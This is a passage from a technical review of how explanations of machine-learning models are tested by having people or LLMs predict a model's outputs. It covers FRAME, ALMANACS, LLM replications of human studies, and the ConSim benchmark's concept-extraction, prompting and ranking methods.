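The simulator's own knowledge affects the score too. In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) argue that the choice of simulator decides which property of a rationale the test measures. If the simulator is a person, the score reflects plausibility, or how well the rationale fits human reasoning. Researchers who use a language model usually want to measure faithfulness, which requires a simulator that reasons much like the explained model. It can't be the same model, because that model would predict its own outputs perfectly without any rationale.

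Chan and colleagues tested the simulators with a rationale that states the explained model's output. A good measure should give this rationale the highest possible score, whether or not the output was correct. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it improved a pretrained simulator's accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 55 points for a simulator with no pretraining. The pretrained simulator could already predict most outputs from its general knowledge, so the rationale could add little.

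For the pretrained simulator, the gain also differed by 33 points between items the explained model got right and items it got wrong, compared with 2 points without pretraining. This is another effect of the task-solving shortcut, since a simulator that knows the correct answers needs an explanation mainly to predict the model's mistakes.

Chan and colleagues then tried to stop people from using their prior knowledge. Five annotators answered 50 questions in plain English and again with every letter shifted by one, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Both versions contain the same information, but people can't apply what they know about the world to a question they can't read. With the rationale that stated the output, their accuracy rose by 52 points in plain English and by 72 in the cipher.

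Enciphering the text makes little difference to a simulator trained from scratch, which has to learn what every symbol means anyway. An LLM simulator prompted with a handful of examples, however, relies on the word meanings it learned in pretraining.

This matters when a concept is labelled wrongly, such as when a direction for teeth always carries the label "attorney, lawyer, counsel". A trained simulator could learn from thousands of examples that this label goes with the output "dentist", so the wrong label would hardly change its score. A prompted LLM would probably be misled by the label, as a person would.

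Training a simulator therefore tests whether an explanation contains information that some learner could extract, while prompting one tests what a reader with prior knowledge picks up from it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) makes a similar distinction, using "faithfulness" for prediction by a trained model and "simulatability" for prediction by people, and points out that an explanation can be faithful without being simulatable. Concept labels are written for readers, so a prompted LLM is the more natural choice for testing them, but it may answer from its prior knowledge and ignore the explanation.

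Chan and colleagues were pessimistic about both kinds of simulator. The rationale that by design scores highest only repeats the output and does not explain how the model reached it. They concluded that research on rationales should move beyond this type of measure.

### GPT-4 reads the explanations

By 2023, language models were also producing more explanations than any group of people could check. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL. To score a description, they had GPT-4 read it in a separate call and predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text. The score depended on how well these simulated activations correlated with the real ones. This resembles simulatability, but like the annotators' task in *SAEExplainer*, it tests a description of one part of a model rather than an explanation of the model's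 outputs.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to predict a model's outputs. The benchmark has yes/no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and sycophancy. The questions have no objectively correct answer, which makes it harder for GPT-4 to succeed by solving the task itself. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and the test questions fill some blanks with phrases that never appear in the learning examples.

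The explained models were two language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each test question, GPT-4 received the ten most similar learning examples, along with the explained model's probability of answering "yes" to each, and estimated that probability for the test question. Only the learning examples came with explanations.

The main score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimate q is from the true probability p:

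p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A perfect estimate scores 0. If the model says "yes" with probability 0.8 and GPT-4 estimates 0.6, the score is about 0.09.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation. Two were attributions, presented as lists of the 25 most important words. The third was a rationale written by the explained model, and the fourth was a similar question to which the model had given a clearly different answer. Without explanations, GPT-4's average score was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, the averages ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second. No method reliably beat the no-explanation baseline. Some individual effects were larger, in both directions. The contrasting questions improved the score on sycophancy from 0.19 to 0.15 for one model, while rationales worsened it on situational awareness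 from 0.12 to 0.27 for the other.

To test whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues replaced the explained model with a simple formula and wrote explanations they knew to be informative. A vague description of the formula lowered GPT-4's score from 0.54 to 0.30, where lower is better, and an explanation giving the exact weights lowered it to 0.16. So GPT-4 could apply a good explanation to new cases, at least for a simple model. This makes it more likely that the four methods provided little useful information, although a real language model's behaviour is harder to describe than a formula.

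Later papers still use this design. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* gives the same predictor a counterfactual question with and without an explanation, and ConSim applies the approach to concepts. The null result comes from an old simulator and explanations of two small models, so it may not hold for current models.

Mills and colleagues also had ten people spend 40 hours each on a sample of the questions. Overall, no explanation clearly helped them either. But on hiring decisions, rationales and attributions did help people, while GPT-4 did equally well without them. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every task. Mills and colleagues infer that their benchmark is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to rate a useless one as useful. That is plausible where GPT-4 already has the information the explanation would give a person. The opposite error is also possible,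 since GPT-4 may benefit from explanations that people can't follow.

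## A human study of explanations repeated with seven language models

Poché and colleagues defend the use of LLMs in ConSim by citing one earlier study, from which they infer that conclusions from LLM participants "tend to correlate with human studies". In that study, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) took an experiment that psychologists had run with people, repeated it with seven language models, and checked whether the results led to the same conclusions. How well the study supports the inference depends on what the original experiment found.

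### Alcohol limits and chemical safety

Celar and Byrne's original experiment, published in 2023, compared two ways of wording an explanation for an app's decision. For example, a causal explanation might be that Zoe was under the legal alcohol limit because she drank little, and a counterfactual explanation that she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Both refer to the same feature of the case, how much she drank.

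The 177 participants, recruited online, formed four groups of 40 to 48 people. Two groups worked with an app that judges whether someone is over the limit to drive, based on weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether the person has eaten. The other two worked with an app that judges whether a chemical is safe to handle, based on five technical measurements. Celar and Byrne made the chemical cases by relabelling the alcohol cases, for example changing units of alcohol to pH, and keeping the numbers the same. The two domains therefore posed the same problem, but people could draw on what they already knew only in the alcohol domain. Within each domain, one group got causal explanations and the other got counterfactual ones.

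Participants first saw 16 cases, each with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated each explanation's helpfulness from 1 to 5. They then saw 16 new cases without decisions or explanations, predicted the app's decisions, and rated their confidence in each prediction. The prediction task is a forward simulation test that, like ConSim, withholds explanations at test time.

Celar and Byrne analysed each of the three measures with a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the group averages differ by more than expected from the spread of answers within the groups. It gives three results per measure: the effect of explanation type, the effect of familiarity, and their interaction, meaning whether the effect of explanation type depends on how familiar the domain is.

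| Measure | Explanation type | Familiarity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Counterfactual higher (p < 0.001) | Alcohol higher (p < 0.001) | None found (p = 0.75) |
| Prediction accuracy | No difference found (p = 0.71) | Alcohol higher (p < 0.001) | None found (p = 0.34) |
| Confidence | No difference found (p = 0.34) | Alcohol higher (p = 0.004) | None found (p = 0.84) |

People found counterfactual explanations more helpful but predicted the app's decisions no better with them. They got 66% right on the alcohol task and 56% on the chemicals task, where guessing gives 50%. The cases were difficult because all were close to the legal limit. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

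### Language models as participants

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, two Mistral models (7B and Nemo), two sizes of Qwen 2 (7B and 72B) and two of Llama 3 (8B and 70B). The models got the same cases, questions and answer choices as the human participants.

Each model ran "in isolation", handling each case separately. Because people learn as they go through the cases, each model also ran "with memory", with its earlier questions and answers kept in the prompt. In isolation, the prediction and confidence questions stayed together because a model can't rate its confidence in a prediction that isn't in its prompt. The prediction prompt also included the 16 earlier cases with their decisions so that the model could learn about the app.

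Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also turned the answers into participants in two ways. They either treated every run as a separate person, or averaged several runs that presented the cases in the same order and called the result an "LLM-user". They then applied the original ANOVA, with as many LLM-users as there had been people.

Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini did best, matching the human study on 6 of the 9 results. Qwen 2 72B matched all three prediction results. All the models agreed with people most on prediction and least on confidence. Larger models did not consistently agree more with people. Llama 3 8B did better than the 70B version, but Qwen 2 72B did much better than the 7B version. Models with memory generally agreed with people more, but their results varied more.

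Averaging runs improved agreement in 11 of 14 cases and left it unchanged in the other three. This counts slightly against the idea that LLMs can simulate a population, because averaging removes variation between simulated participants instead of reproducing the variation between people.

Averaging runs also changes what the ANOVA measures. Suppose two groups of 88 participants differ by 0.1 points in their average rating, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. That difference is far from significant. If each participant's rating is instead the average of 25 independent runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 and the same difference becomes highly significant. Whether an effect is significant in the LLM data can therefore depend on how many runs the researchers average.

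### What six out of nine is worth

Five of the nine human results are null results. People who answered every question at random would match about five of the nine, because their groups would rarely differ significantly. This comparison is rough, since Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also took into account which averages were higher, but it suggests that the two best models beat random answers by about one result. The other five models did worse.

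The complete agreement on prediction has the same weakness. Two of those three results are null, and the third is that predictions were better for alcohol than for chemicals. A language model could easily reproduce the third result without using the explanations. The alcohol app followed the Widmark formula, a standard way of estimating blood alcohol, and its decisions were always correct, so a model with rough knowledge of how drinking affects people can predict them through the task-solving shortcut.

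Most importantly for ConSim, only one of the nine results shows that one type of explanation is better than another, and it concerns helpfulness ratings. On prediction, people showed no difference between the explanations, so an LLM had no better explanation to identify. An LLM's agreement with people that two explanations are equally useful is some evidence, but it doesn't show that the LLM could rank six concept extraction methods in the order people would.

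Bombassei De Bona and colleagues repeated only the first of Celar and Byrne's experiments. Others would have been harder tests for the LLMs. In one, 173 new participants decided for themselves whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones, so here the LLMs would have had a difference in accuracy to reproduce. In another, the app was always wrong, and people predicted it less accurately for alcohol than for chemicals because their own knowledge misled them. An LLM that relied on prior knowledge should do badly there too.

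They also acknowledge that they covered only one study of two similar types of explanation, and that the original materials or answers may have been in the models' training data. For GPT-4o mini and the two Mistral models, the answers only partly met the assumptions of the ANOVA, so they avoid strong conclusions about those three models. GPT-4o mini is one of the two models that reached six out of nine, and it is the main LLM simulator in ConSim. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the explanations used concepts.

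### Matching conclusions and matching ratings

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues distinguish agreement on conclusions, such as which explanation is better, from agreement on the ratings themselves. An LLM can match people on one but not the other. Suppose people give counterfactual explanations an average of 4.0 for helpfulness and causal ones 3.5. An LLM that gives them 3.0 and 2.5 is a point off on both but ranks them correctly. An LLM that gives both 3.75 is only a quarter of a point off, but it misses the more important result, that people found the counterfactual explanations more helpful.

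Qwen 2 72B's helpfulness ratings were fairly close to people's, especially for alcohol. Its prediction accuracy differed noticeably from theirs, though its predictions led to the same conclusions. Its confidence ratings differed most from people's.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition under which an LLM is sure to preserve the order. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the LLM's errors, so that its own averages are μ₁ + ε₁ and μ₂ + ε₂. The order is the same whenever

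|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

Large errors don't change the ranking of two explanations if they are similar for both. But the closer the explanations are in usefulness to people, the smaller the difference in errors that could reverse their order.

Several later papers measure agreement on ratings. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025) had 206 people rate 30 counterfactual explanations for qualities such as feasibility and trust. They sorted the average ratings into low, medium and high, and GPT-4 chose the right category 63% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Two Llama models reached 85% after training on some of the ratings. However, the test included explanations whose ratings on other qualities the models had already seen, and most of the qualities were correlated. On six explanations left out of training, the best result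 was 81%.

In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) asked an LLM to play roles such as manager or developer and rate explanations from five methods, including LIME and SHAP. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.69. This could help predict which explanations people will like, but ratings are a poor guide to simulatability, as Hase and Bansal found. Celar and Byrne's participants found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but the counterfactual ones didn't help them predict the app's decisions any better.

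### Later repetitions

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a prediction task as well as ratings. GPT-4o, a Mistral model and people had to tell two species of iris apart with a LIME explanation, an explanation based on similar flowers, or no explanation. Wang and colleagues concluded that LLMs could rate explanations effectively but were not ready to replace human judges. The explanations were visible during the prediction task, so a high score could also reflect label leakage.

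Kenny and colleagues made the largest attempt so far, adapting five human studies for 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They compared rankings using Spearman's ρ, which, like Kendall's τ, runs from −1 to 1. The table shows the average over the 14 models.

| Task | What the study compared | Average ρ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict an outcome | Counterfactual, causal and no explanations | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) |
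| Judging people's incomes | Similar cases, feature scores and no AI advice | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) |
| Deciding whether to see a film | Five explanations of a recommendation and none | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) |
| Improving a diabetes classifier | Information about the data, the model or both | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) |
| Responding to a rejected loan | Plans that require smaller or larger changes | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) |

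The overall average was 0.65, and averages for individual models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. This is much broader evidence than a single experiment provides. But three conditions can be ranked in only six ways, and half of those rankings give a ρ of at least 0.5, so a positive score from one model on one of these tasks means little. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the human rankings, even though some of the differences behind those rankings were not statistically significant.

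The first task in the table is the closest to simulatability. It comes from another study of the blood alcohol app, in which people were right 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% without any. Because LLMs have probably learned the Widmark formula, Kenny and colleagues replaced it with an invented rule and gave the features neutral names such as X1. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order of the three conditions, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

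This result is encouraging, but the adaptation may have favoured it. Every model saw five labelled examples. The counterfactual condition added an altered version of each one with the opposite outcome, making ten labelled examples, while the causal condition added only a sentence naming a relevant feature. Counterfactual explanations could have come first because they contained more data. All the models also worked from the same five examples, so the 14 matching results are not independent.

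Kenny and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced larger differences between people's average scores more easily. Across 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies, the size of the human difference had a correlation of 0.54 with the share of models that ordered the pair correctly. This fits the inequality above and is a reason for caution about ConSim. Kenny and colleagues expect rankings to hold best for explanations of clearly different kinds, but ConSim mostly compares extraction methods whose concepts are shown to the simulator in the same format. If people would find those methods similarly useful, small differences in how an LLM reads the word lists could decide the ranking.

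In one of their tests, participants sorted biographies into five professions with or without an AI's help. The LLMs did so well unaided that explanations had little room to improve their accuracy, so Kenny and colleagues advise extra caution with text classification. However, their participants had to name the person's real profession, whereas simulators in ConSim predict the explained model's answer.

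## How ConSim scores a concept-based explanation

To score an explanation in ConSim, Poché and colleagues extract concepts from the explained model, describe them in words and work out how much each concept matters. They put this explanation in a prompt and ask an LLM to predict 20 of the model's outputs. After thousands of prompts, they rank the extraction methods by how often each beats the others under the same conditions.

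### From activations to concepts and back

ConSim first splits the explained model, f(x) = g(h(x)), at its penultimate layer, so h does almost all the processing and g only turns the last activations into a class. Two of the explained models, DistilBERT and T5, are language models with extra training for each classification task. Poché and colleagues prompted the third, Llama 3 8B, instead of training it. For Llama, g is the step that scores every possible next word, and they limited it to the class names.

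NMF needs activations that are never negative, so Poché and colleagues also trained second versions of DistilBERT and T5 on the tasks, with an added operation that sets negative values to zero before the split. This gives five explained models, and NMF works only on the two modified ones.

Each extraction method provides a function t that turns a text's activations a into a list u of concept strengths. A second function, t⁻¹, turns the strengths back into activations. Suppose a biography has a strength of 2.0 on the teeth concept and 1.0 on the concept made up of Indian names and places. The way back adds 2.0 times the first direction to 1.0 times the second. If the table W has one direction per row, we can write this sum as uW. The methods differ in how they find W and how they calculate u:

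| Method | From activations to concepts, t(a) | Back to activations, t⁻¹(u) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | (a − μ)Wᵀ | uW + μ |
| SVD | aWᵀ | uW |
| ICA | (a − μ)W⁺ | uW + μ |
| NMF | the non-negative u that brings uW closest to a | uW |
| SAE | first half of the network | second half of the network |

Here μ is the average activation, Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped, and W⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a table that isn't square. NMF has no direct formula for t, so the computer has to search for the best u for each new text. Converting concepts back into activations is usually only approximate, because 20 concepts can't preserve all the information in hundreds of activations.

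Poché and colleagues also included a comparison called NoProjection, which skips extraction and treats each individual activation as a concept. It shows whether looking for directions helps enough to justify the extra work.

Each method finds one set of concepts for all classes, whereas many earlier methods found a separate set for each class. Some datasets were too small for extraction to work well, so Poché and colleagues added fragments made by splitting the texts at punctuation marks. They used standard settings for every method except the SAE, which they trained for up to 100,000 steps with a sparsity penalty of 0.001.

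Poché and colleagues tried between 3 and 500 concepts, although some large ICA and NMF runs took too long to finish. For each pair of dataset and method, they chose the number using two extra sets of texts that they did not use for the main results. The best number was often very high, but the prompts leave out unimportant concepts, so the LLM did not have to read hundreds of word lists.

### Putting the concepts into words

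Poché and colleagues call the five-word lists described earlier concept maximally activating words (CMAW). To find them, they run each reasonably frequent word in the dataset through the model as if it were a complete text:

CMAW(i) = the five words x with the largest t(h(x))ᵢ

If the concept can have negative strengths, as in PCA, the description also includes the five words with the lowest values.

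CMAW takes little compute and requires only the explained model. But because the model receives each word alone, CMAW may describe a direction badly if the direction responds to a whole phrase or to the style of a text. For example, a direction that detects lists of accepted insurance plans might not respond much to any one word.

The other way to describe a direction is o1 concept alignment (o1CA). Poché and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model for concept labels that might be relevant, along with sentences that illustrate each label. They ran the sentences through the explained model and gave each direction the label whose sentences activated it most on average. If Xⱼ is the set of sentences for label j, the formula is:

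o1CA(i) = the label j with the largest average of t(h(x))ᵢ over the sentences x in Xⱼ

This method gives every direction a label, even when none of the candidate labels fits. If o1 never generated a label for Indian names and places, the direction that links them to dentists would get the closest available label, and the reader would not learn of the link.

A more common method among researchers who study the internals of language models is to show an LLM the texts that most activate a direction and ask it for a label. Poché and colleagues left this method out because it costs much more per concept. They tested LLM-written descriptions only in the 2026 replication.

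### How much each concept counts

A concept's importance for a prediction depends on how strongly it is present and on how much the class score changes when its strength changes. ConSim multiplies the two:

φᵢ(u) = uᵢ × ∂z/∂uᵢ

Here z is the score g gives a class from the reconstructed activations t⁻¹(u), and the derivative ∂z/∂uᵢ measures how fast that score rises as concept i gets stronger. ConSim computes a concept's global importance to a class by averaging its local importance φᵢ over all the training texts that the reconstructed model puts in that class.

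The method, gradient times input, can be misleading in the middle of a network, where a concept's effect may change as its strength grows. But if g is a single linear layer, φᵢ is exactly the amount that concept i adds to the class score. Fel and colleagues proved that gradient times input is one of the optimal methods at the penultimate layer. Poché and colleagues chose it for this reason and because it is simple and fast.

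Faithfulness can affect a ConSim score in part because concept importance is computed from the reconstructed activations, while the score compares the LLM's predictions with the original model's outputs. If a method reconstructs the activations poorly, it explains a slightly different model, so its score should be lower.

Before the values go into a prompt, ConSim divides each one by the sum of all their absolute values, so that the sizes add up to 1. It then replaces the numbers with signs:

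| Normalised importance | Sign in the prompt |
|---|---|
| −1 to −0.3 | −− |
| −0.3 to −0.05 | − |
| between −0.05 and 0.05 | left out |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | + |
| 0.3 to 1 | ++ |

For example, suppose a biography has a teeth concept with strength 2.0, an Indian concept with strength 1.0 and a nursing concept with strength 0.5, and the derivatives for the class "dentist" are 1.2, 0.5 and −0.2. The local importances are then 2.4, 0.5 and −0.1. Their absolute values add up to 3.0, so the normalised importances are 0.80, 0.17 and −0.03. The prompt would show "++" for teeth and "+" for the Indian concept, and leave out nursing.

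Poché and colleagues chose the cut-offs arbitrarily. They used signs because they thought LLMs were unable to compare numbers, and because in early tests signs worked better than numbers or words such as "high" and "low".

The 0.05 threshold applies twice. A concept can appear in the prompt only if its global importance is above 0.05, in either direction, for at least one class. Of these concepts, each local explanation shows only those whose local importance also passes the threshold. So a concept that rarely matters but decides the output for one unusual biography can be missing from that biography's explanation. This is a weakness in a test that focuses on the model's mistakes, since rare concepts may cause some of them.

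Anyone rebuilding the method should follow the original definition of the 0.05 threshold. Poché and colleagues later released ConSim as part of the software library Interpreto, whose documentation instead describes the threshold as a cumulative importance.

### Three phases and five prompts

The prompt follows the order of a human simulatability study. In the initial phase, the LLM gets a description of the task and the class names. It may also get a global explanation, which contains the word lists and each class's important concepts. In the learning phase, it may get 20 texts with the explained model's outputs, with or without a local explanation for each text. In the evaluation phase, it gets 20 new texts without explanations and predicts the model's outputs for them.

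ConSim combines these parts into five prompt types. NE stands for no explanation and E for explanation:

| Prompt | Task description | Global explanation | Learning examples with outputs | Local explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NE1 | yes | no | no | no |
| E1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| NE2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| E2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| E3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

NE1 is the baseline for E1, and NE2 is the baseline for both E2 and E3, so the learning examples are the same within each comparison. E2 and E3 differ only in the local explanations, so comparing them shows whether local explanations help an LLM that already has the global explanation.

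The NE1 prompt contains no information about how the explained model behaves, so any score above chance must come from what the LLM already knows about the task, including which texts are easy to misread.

Each of the five prompts also has an anonymised version, which replaces the class names in the prompt and expected answers with neutral names such as Class_0. The LLM then has to use the examples or explanations to work out what each class stands for.

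Interpreto adds a sixth prompt, which gives local explanations for the test texts as well. Those explanations would probably reveal the model's outputs, so Poché and colleagues offer it only as an upper limit and warn that its result is not a ConSim score.

### Forty texts, half of them errors

For each dataset and explained model, Poché and colleagues draw 40 texts spread evenly over the classes, 20 that the model classifies correctly and 20 that it classifies wrongly. They shuffle the texts and use 20 as learning examples and 20 for the test. They draw five such sets, each with a different random seed.

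Because half the texts are errors, the expected score has a simple form:

expected score = ½ × (share of the model's correct outputs that the simulator matches) + ½ × (share of its errors that the simulator matches)

A simulator that always gives the gold label scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator that matched every correct output would also have to match at least 40% of the errors.

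Matching an error is harder when there are more classes. With two classes, a simulator that correctly predicts an error also gets the model's answer right, but with ten professions it must still identify which of the nine wrong labels the model gave. It might correctly predict that the model will misclassify a surgeon's biography, but not whether the output will be "physician" or "professor".

The 40 texts are balanced as a whole, but after the shuffle the 20 test texts may contain more or fewer than 10 errors. About one set in nine will have fewer than 8 or more than 12, and a simulator that always gives the gold label will then score above 0.6 or below 0.4. This doesn't bias the comparison between methods, since they are all tested on the same texts, but it's another reason not to rely heavily on a single score.

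Because of this selection, about half of the learning examples are also errors, so the model looks far less accurate to the LLM than it is. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the LLM would predict the model's outputs on ordinary texts, and the Interpreto documentation warns against comparing the score with accuracy on the full dataset.

### The biography prompt

Poché and colleagues print one complete E3 prompt, shortened to ten learning examples and ten test texts. It is for the non-negative version of T5, with 20 NMF concepts described using CMAW. The prompt begins "You are a classifier. For each sample, you have to predict the class." It then lists the ten professions and introduces the concepts, their importance and the labelled examples that follow.

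The LLM isn't told to imitate another model in this instruction, which refers to the explained model's outputs as labels and doesn't mention that some of them are wrong. An LLM that always gives the correct profession is therefore following the prompt, but it will lose about half the points. Participants in human studies, by contrast, knew that they had to predict a system's outputs. In the 2026 replication, Poché and colleagues tested an explicit instruction to simulate the classifier, and the results bear on whether LLMs use the explanations.

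The global explanation shows 15 of the 20 concepts. This is the part that concerns five of the ten professions:

| Class | Concepts that count towards it, each with a single "+" |
|---|---|
| dentist | dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth |
| | patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india |
| surgeon | surgeon, neurosurgery, surgery, surgeons, surgical |
| | paris, mit, france, vincent |
| physician | immunology, pathology, cardiology, radiology, epidemiology |
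| | medicine, metabolism, healthcare, doctors, arab |
| | paris, mit, france, vincent |
| nurse | nurses, nurse, nursing, emergency, obstetrics |
| attorney | attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel |

For nine of the ten professions, at least one concept's word list includes the name of the profession. These lists add little to what the LLM can guess from the class names. Any useful information is in the odd concepts, such as the Indian names under "dentist" or the French ones under both "surgeon" and "physician".

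The signs also show how much of the explanation the prompt leaves out. "Nurse" has one concept with a single "+", so this concept accounts for less than 30% of the total importance for that class. More than 70% is spread over concepts whose individual importance is too small for them to appear in the prompt. The same is true of four other professions.

The learning phase has three blocks, which list all the texts, then the concepts that contributed to each output, then all the outputs. To learn from one example, the LLM has to connect entries from different places. For instance, one text mentions an interest in dental procedures. Its entry in the second block lists concepts 12 and 14, each with a "+". The word lists for these concepts appear earlier, and the output, "dentist", is in the third block.

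Another example is hard to make sense of. The text mentions a man with a genetic condition called Alport syndrome, and the model outputs "surgeon". In the local explanation, the surgery and French concepts count against this output, while the journalism concept and one made up of English first names and "London" count in favour. Yet in the global explanation, the surgery and French concepts are the ones that support "surgeon".

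One possible reason is that the local signs refer to a class other than the one the model chose, because the published importance formula doesn't specify which class's score to use. Another is that g is not linear in this version of T5, so a concept's effect can change from text to text. Either way, a careful reader would learn something wrong or nothing at all from this example.

All of this goes into the system prompt. The test texts follow in a user message, and the LLM answers all of them in a single reply, one line per text. One test text begins by saying that Dr Shaileshwar Kumar practises at a dental clinic in Rajdanga, and the LLM answers "dentist". The teeth concept, the Indian concept and common sense all point to that answer, so even if it matches the model's output, we can't tell whether the explanation helped.

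### From scores to a ranking

If Ψ(x) is the LLM's prediction for a text x, the simulatability score for a prompt is:

score = (number of test texts with Ψ(x) = f(x)) / (number of test texts)

A single score from 20 texts is crude, but the test is cheap to repeat. Poché and colleagues spent about $7 running roughly 24,000 prompts, averaging about 2,000 tokens each, with GPT-4o mini, compared with about $17,000 for the participants in the human study sketched earlier.

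Combining these scores is difficult because scores from different settings aren't comparable. A setting is everything in the experiment except the extraction method being compared: the dataset, the explained model, the set of texts, the way of describing concepts, the prompt type and the LLM. Random guessing gives 0.5 on film reviews with two classes and 0.1 on biographies with ten, so a score of 0.5 could mean complete failure on the reviews and considerable success on the biographies. Some explained models also make mistakes that are easier to predict.

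Averaging all the scores for each method would also be misleading because NMF works on only two of the five explained models. If those two happened to be easy to predict, NMF would have a high average without being a better method.

Poché and colleagues therefore borrow a voting rule, Copeland's method. Each setting acts as a voter that ranks the methods by score. For each pair of methods, i and j, method i gets 2 points for every setting in which it scores higher than j, 1 point for a tie and 0 points for a lower score. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, is Pᵢⱼ. A method's rank depends on how many others it at least ties with overall:

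rank(i) = number of methods + 1 − number of methods j with Pᵢⱼ ≥ 50

The count includes the method itself, since Pᵢᵢ is always 50. A method that beats all the others therefore has rank 1.

Suppose methods A, B and C have these invented scores in four settings:

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Film reviews, first set of texts | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2. Film reviews, second set of texts | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
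| 3. Biographies, real class names | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 4. Biographies, anonymised classes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A beats B in the first three settings and loses in the fourth, which gives A 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6 of 8 points, or 75%. Against C, A has two wins, a tie and a loss, for 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5 points, or 62.5%. B against C gives 1 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 5 points, also 62.5%. The full table of percentages is:

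| Method | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 75 | 62.5 | 1 |
| B | 25 | 50 | 62.5 | 2 |
| C | 37.5 | 37.5 | 50 | 3 |

A ranks first, although B has the higher average score (0.575 against about 0.54). A beat B on three datasets by a single text each, and B beat A on one by six texts. Copeland's method ignores the size of a win, so one easy dataset with large gaps can't determine the whole ranking. But this also means a method can rank first because of many wins too small to matter in practice.

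The rule can produce shared ranks. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, all three would have rank 2 and none would be first.

The ranking has seven candidates: the five extraction methods, NoProjection, and NoExplanation, which is the matching baseline prompt. With the baseline included, the ranking also compares each method with giving no explanation. An extraction method that ranks below NoExplanation made the LLM's predictions worse more often than it improved them, or at least lost to more of the other candidates than NoExplanation did. The same procedure ranks CMAW against o1CA.

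To measure the size of the differences, Poché and colleagues also calculate the average gap between each pair of methods over the settings they share, and use a t-test to check whether it differs from zero. In the example, the average gap between A and B is −0.0375, which favours B. When the average gap and the rank disagree like this, the rank alone is a poor guide to which method to use.

The settings also violate a standard t-test's assumption of independence, because for a given dataset and explained model, all the prompt types and both ways of describing concepts use the same five sets of texts. Each combination of dataset and model contributes at most 100 different test texts, no matter how many prompts the researchers run.

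## What ConSim found and how consistent its rankings are

The main ConSim experiment used GPT-4o mini as the simulator on four datasets: the biographies, two sets of film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), and tweets that each express one of four emotions. It covered five explained models and 24,560 settings in total, although an appendix gives 23,360. Poché and colleagues conclude that LLMs rank explanation methods consistently. Their results support this fairly well for the best and worst methods, and less well for those in between.

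### The overall order

NMF ranks first, and sparse autoencoders (SAE) and ICA share second place. The table also compares each method with giving no explanation.

| Rank | Method | Wins against no explanation | Average gain over no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NMF | 65% | 7.6 points |
| 2 | SAE | 57% | 3.9 points |
| 2 | ICA | 57% | 3.5 points |
| 4 | NoProjection (raw neurons) | 53% | 2.1 points |
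| 5 | No explanation | – | – |
| 6 | PCA | 47% | −1.8 points |
| 7 | SVD | 44% | −2.8 points |

On average, SAE concepts helped GPT-4o mini correctly predict less than one extra text per test of 20, a gain of under 5 points. The averages combine prompts with real class names, where explanations made little difference, and prompts with anonymised classes, where they helped more. PCA and SVD concepts made the predictions slightly worse.

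NMF's lead is harder to interpret because NMF ran only on the modified versions of DistilBERT and T5. In the settings it shared with each method, NMF beat ICA by 4.2 points but raw neurons by only 1.0. Raw neurons must therefore have been about 3 points ahead of ICA on those two models, although ICA was 1.3 points ahead over all five.

The rankings for individual models show the same pattern. Raw neurons ranked first on the modified DistilBERT and second on the modified T5, but on the unmodified versions they ranked below giving no explanation. Poché and colleagues think NMF and SAEs do well because their concepts are non-negative and only a few are active at once. The neurons of the modified models are also non-negative, and many are probably zero for any given text. So part of NMF's apparent advantage may come from the change to the model, and searching for directions may add little once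 the model has been modified.

### Four datasets

NMF is first on every dataset, but the other places change considerably:

| Dataset | NMF | SAE | ICA | Raw neurons | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| IMDB reviews | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
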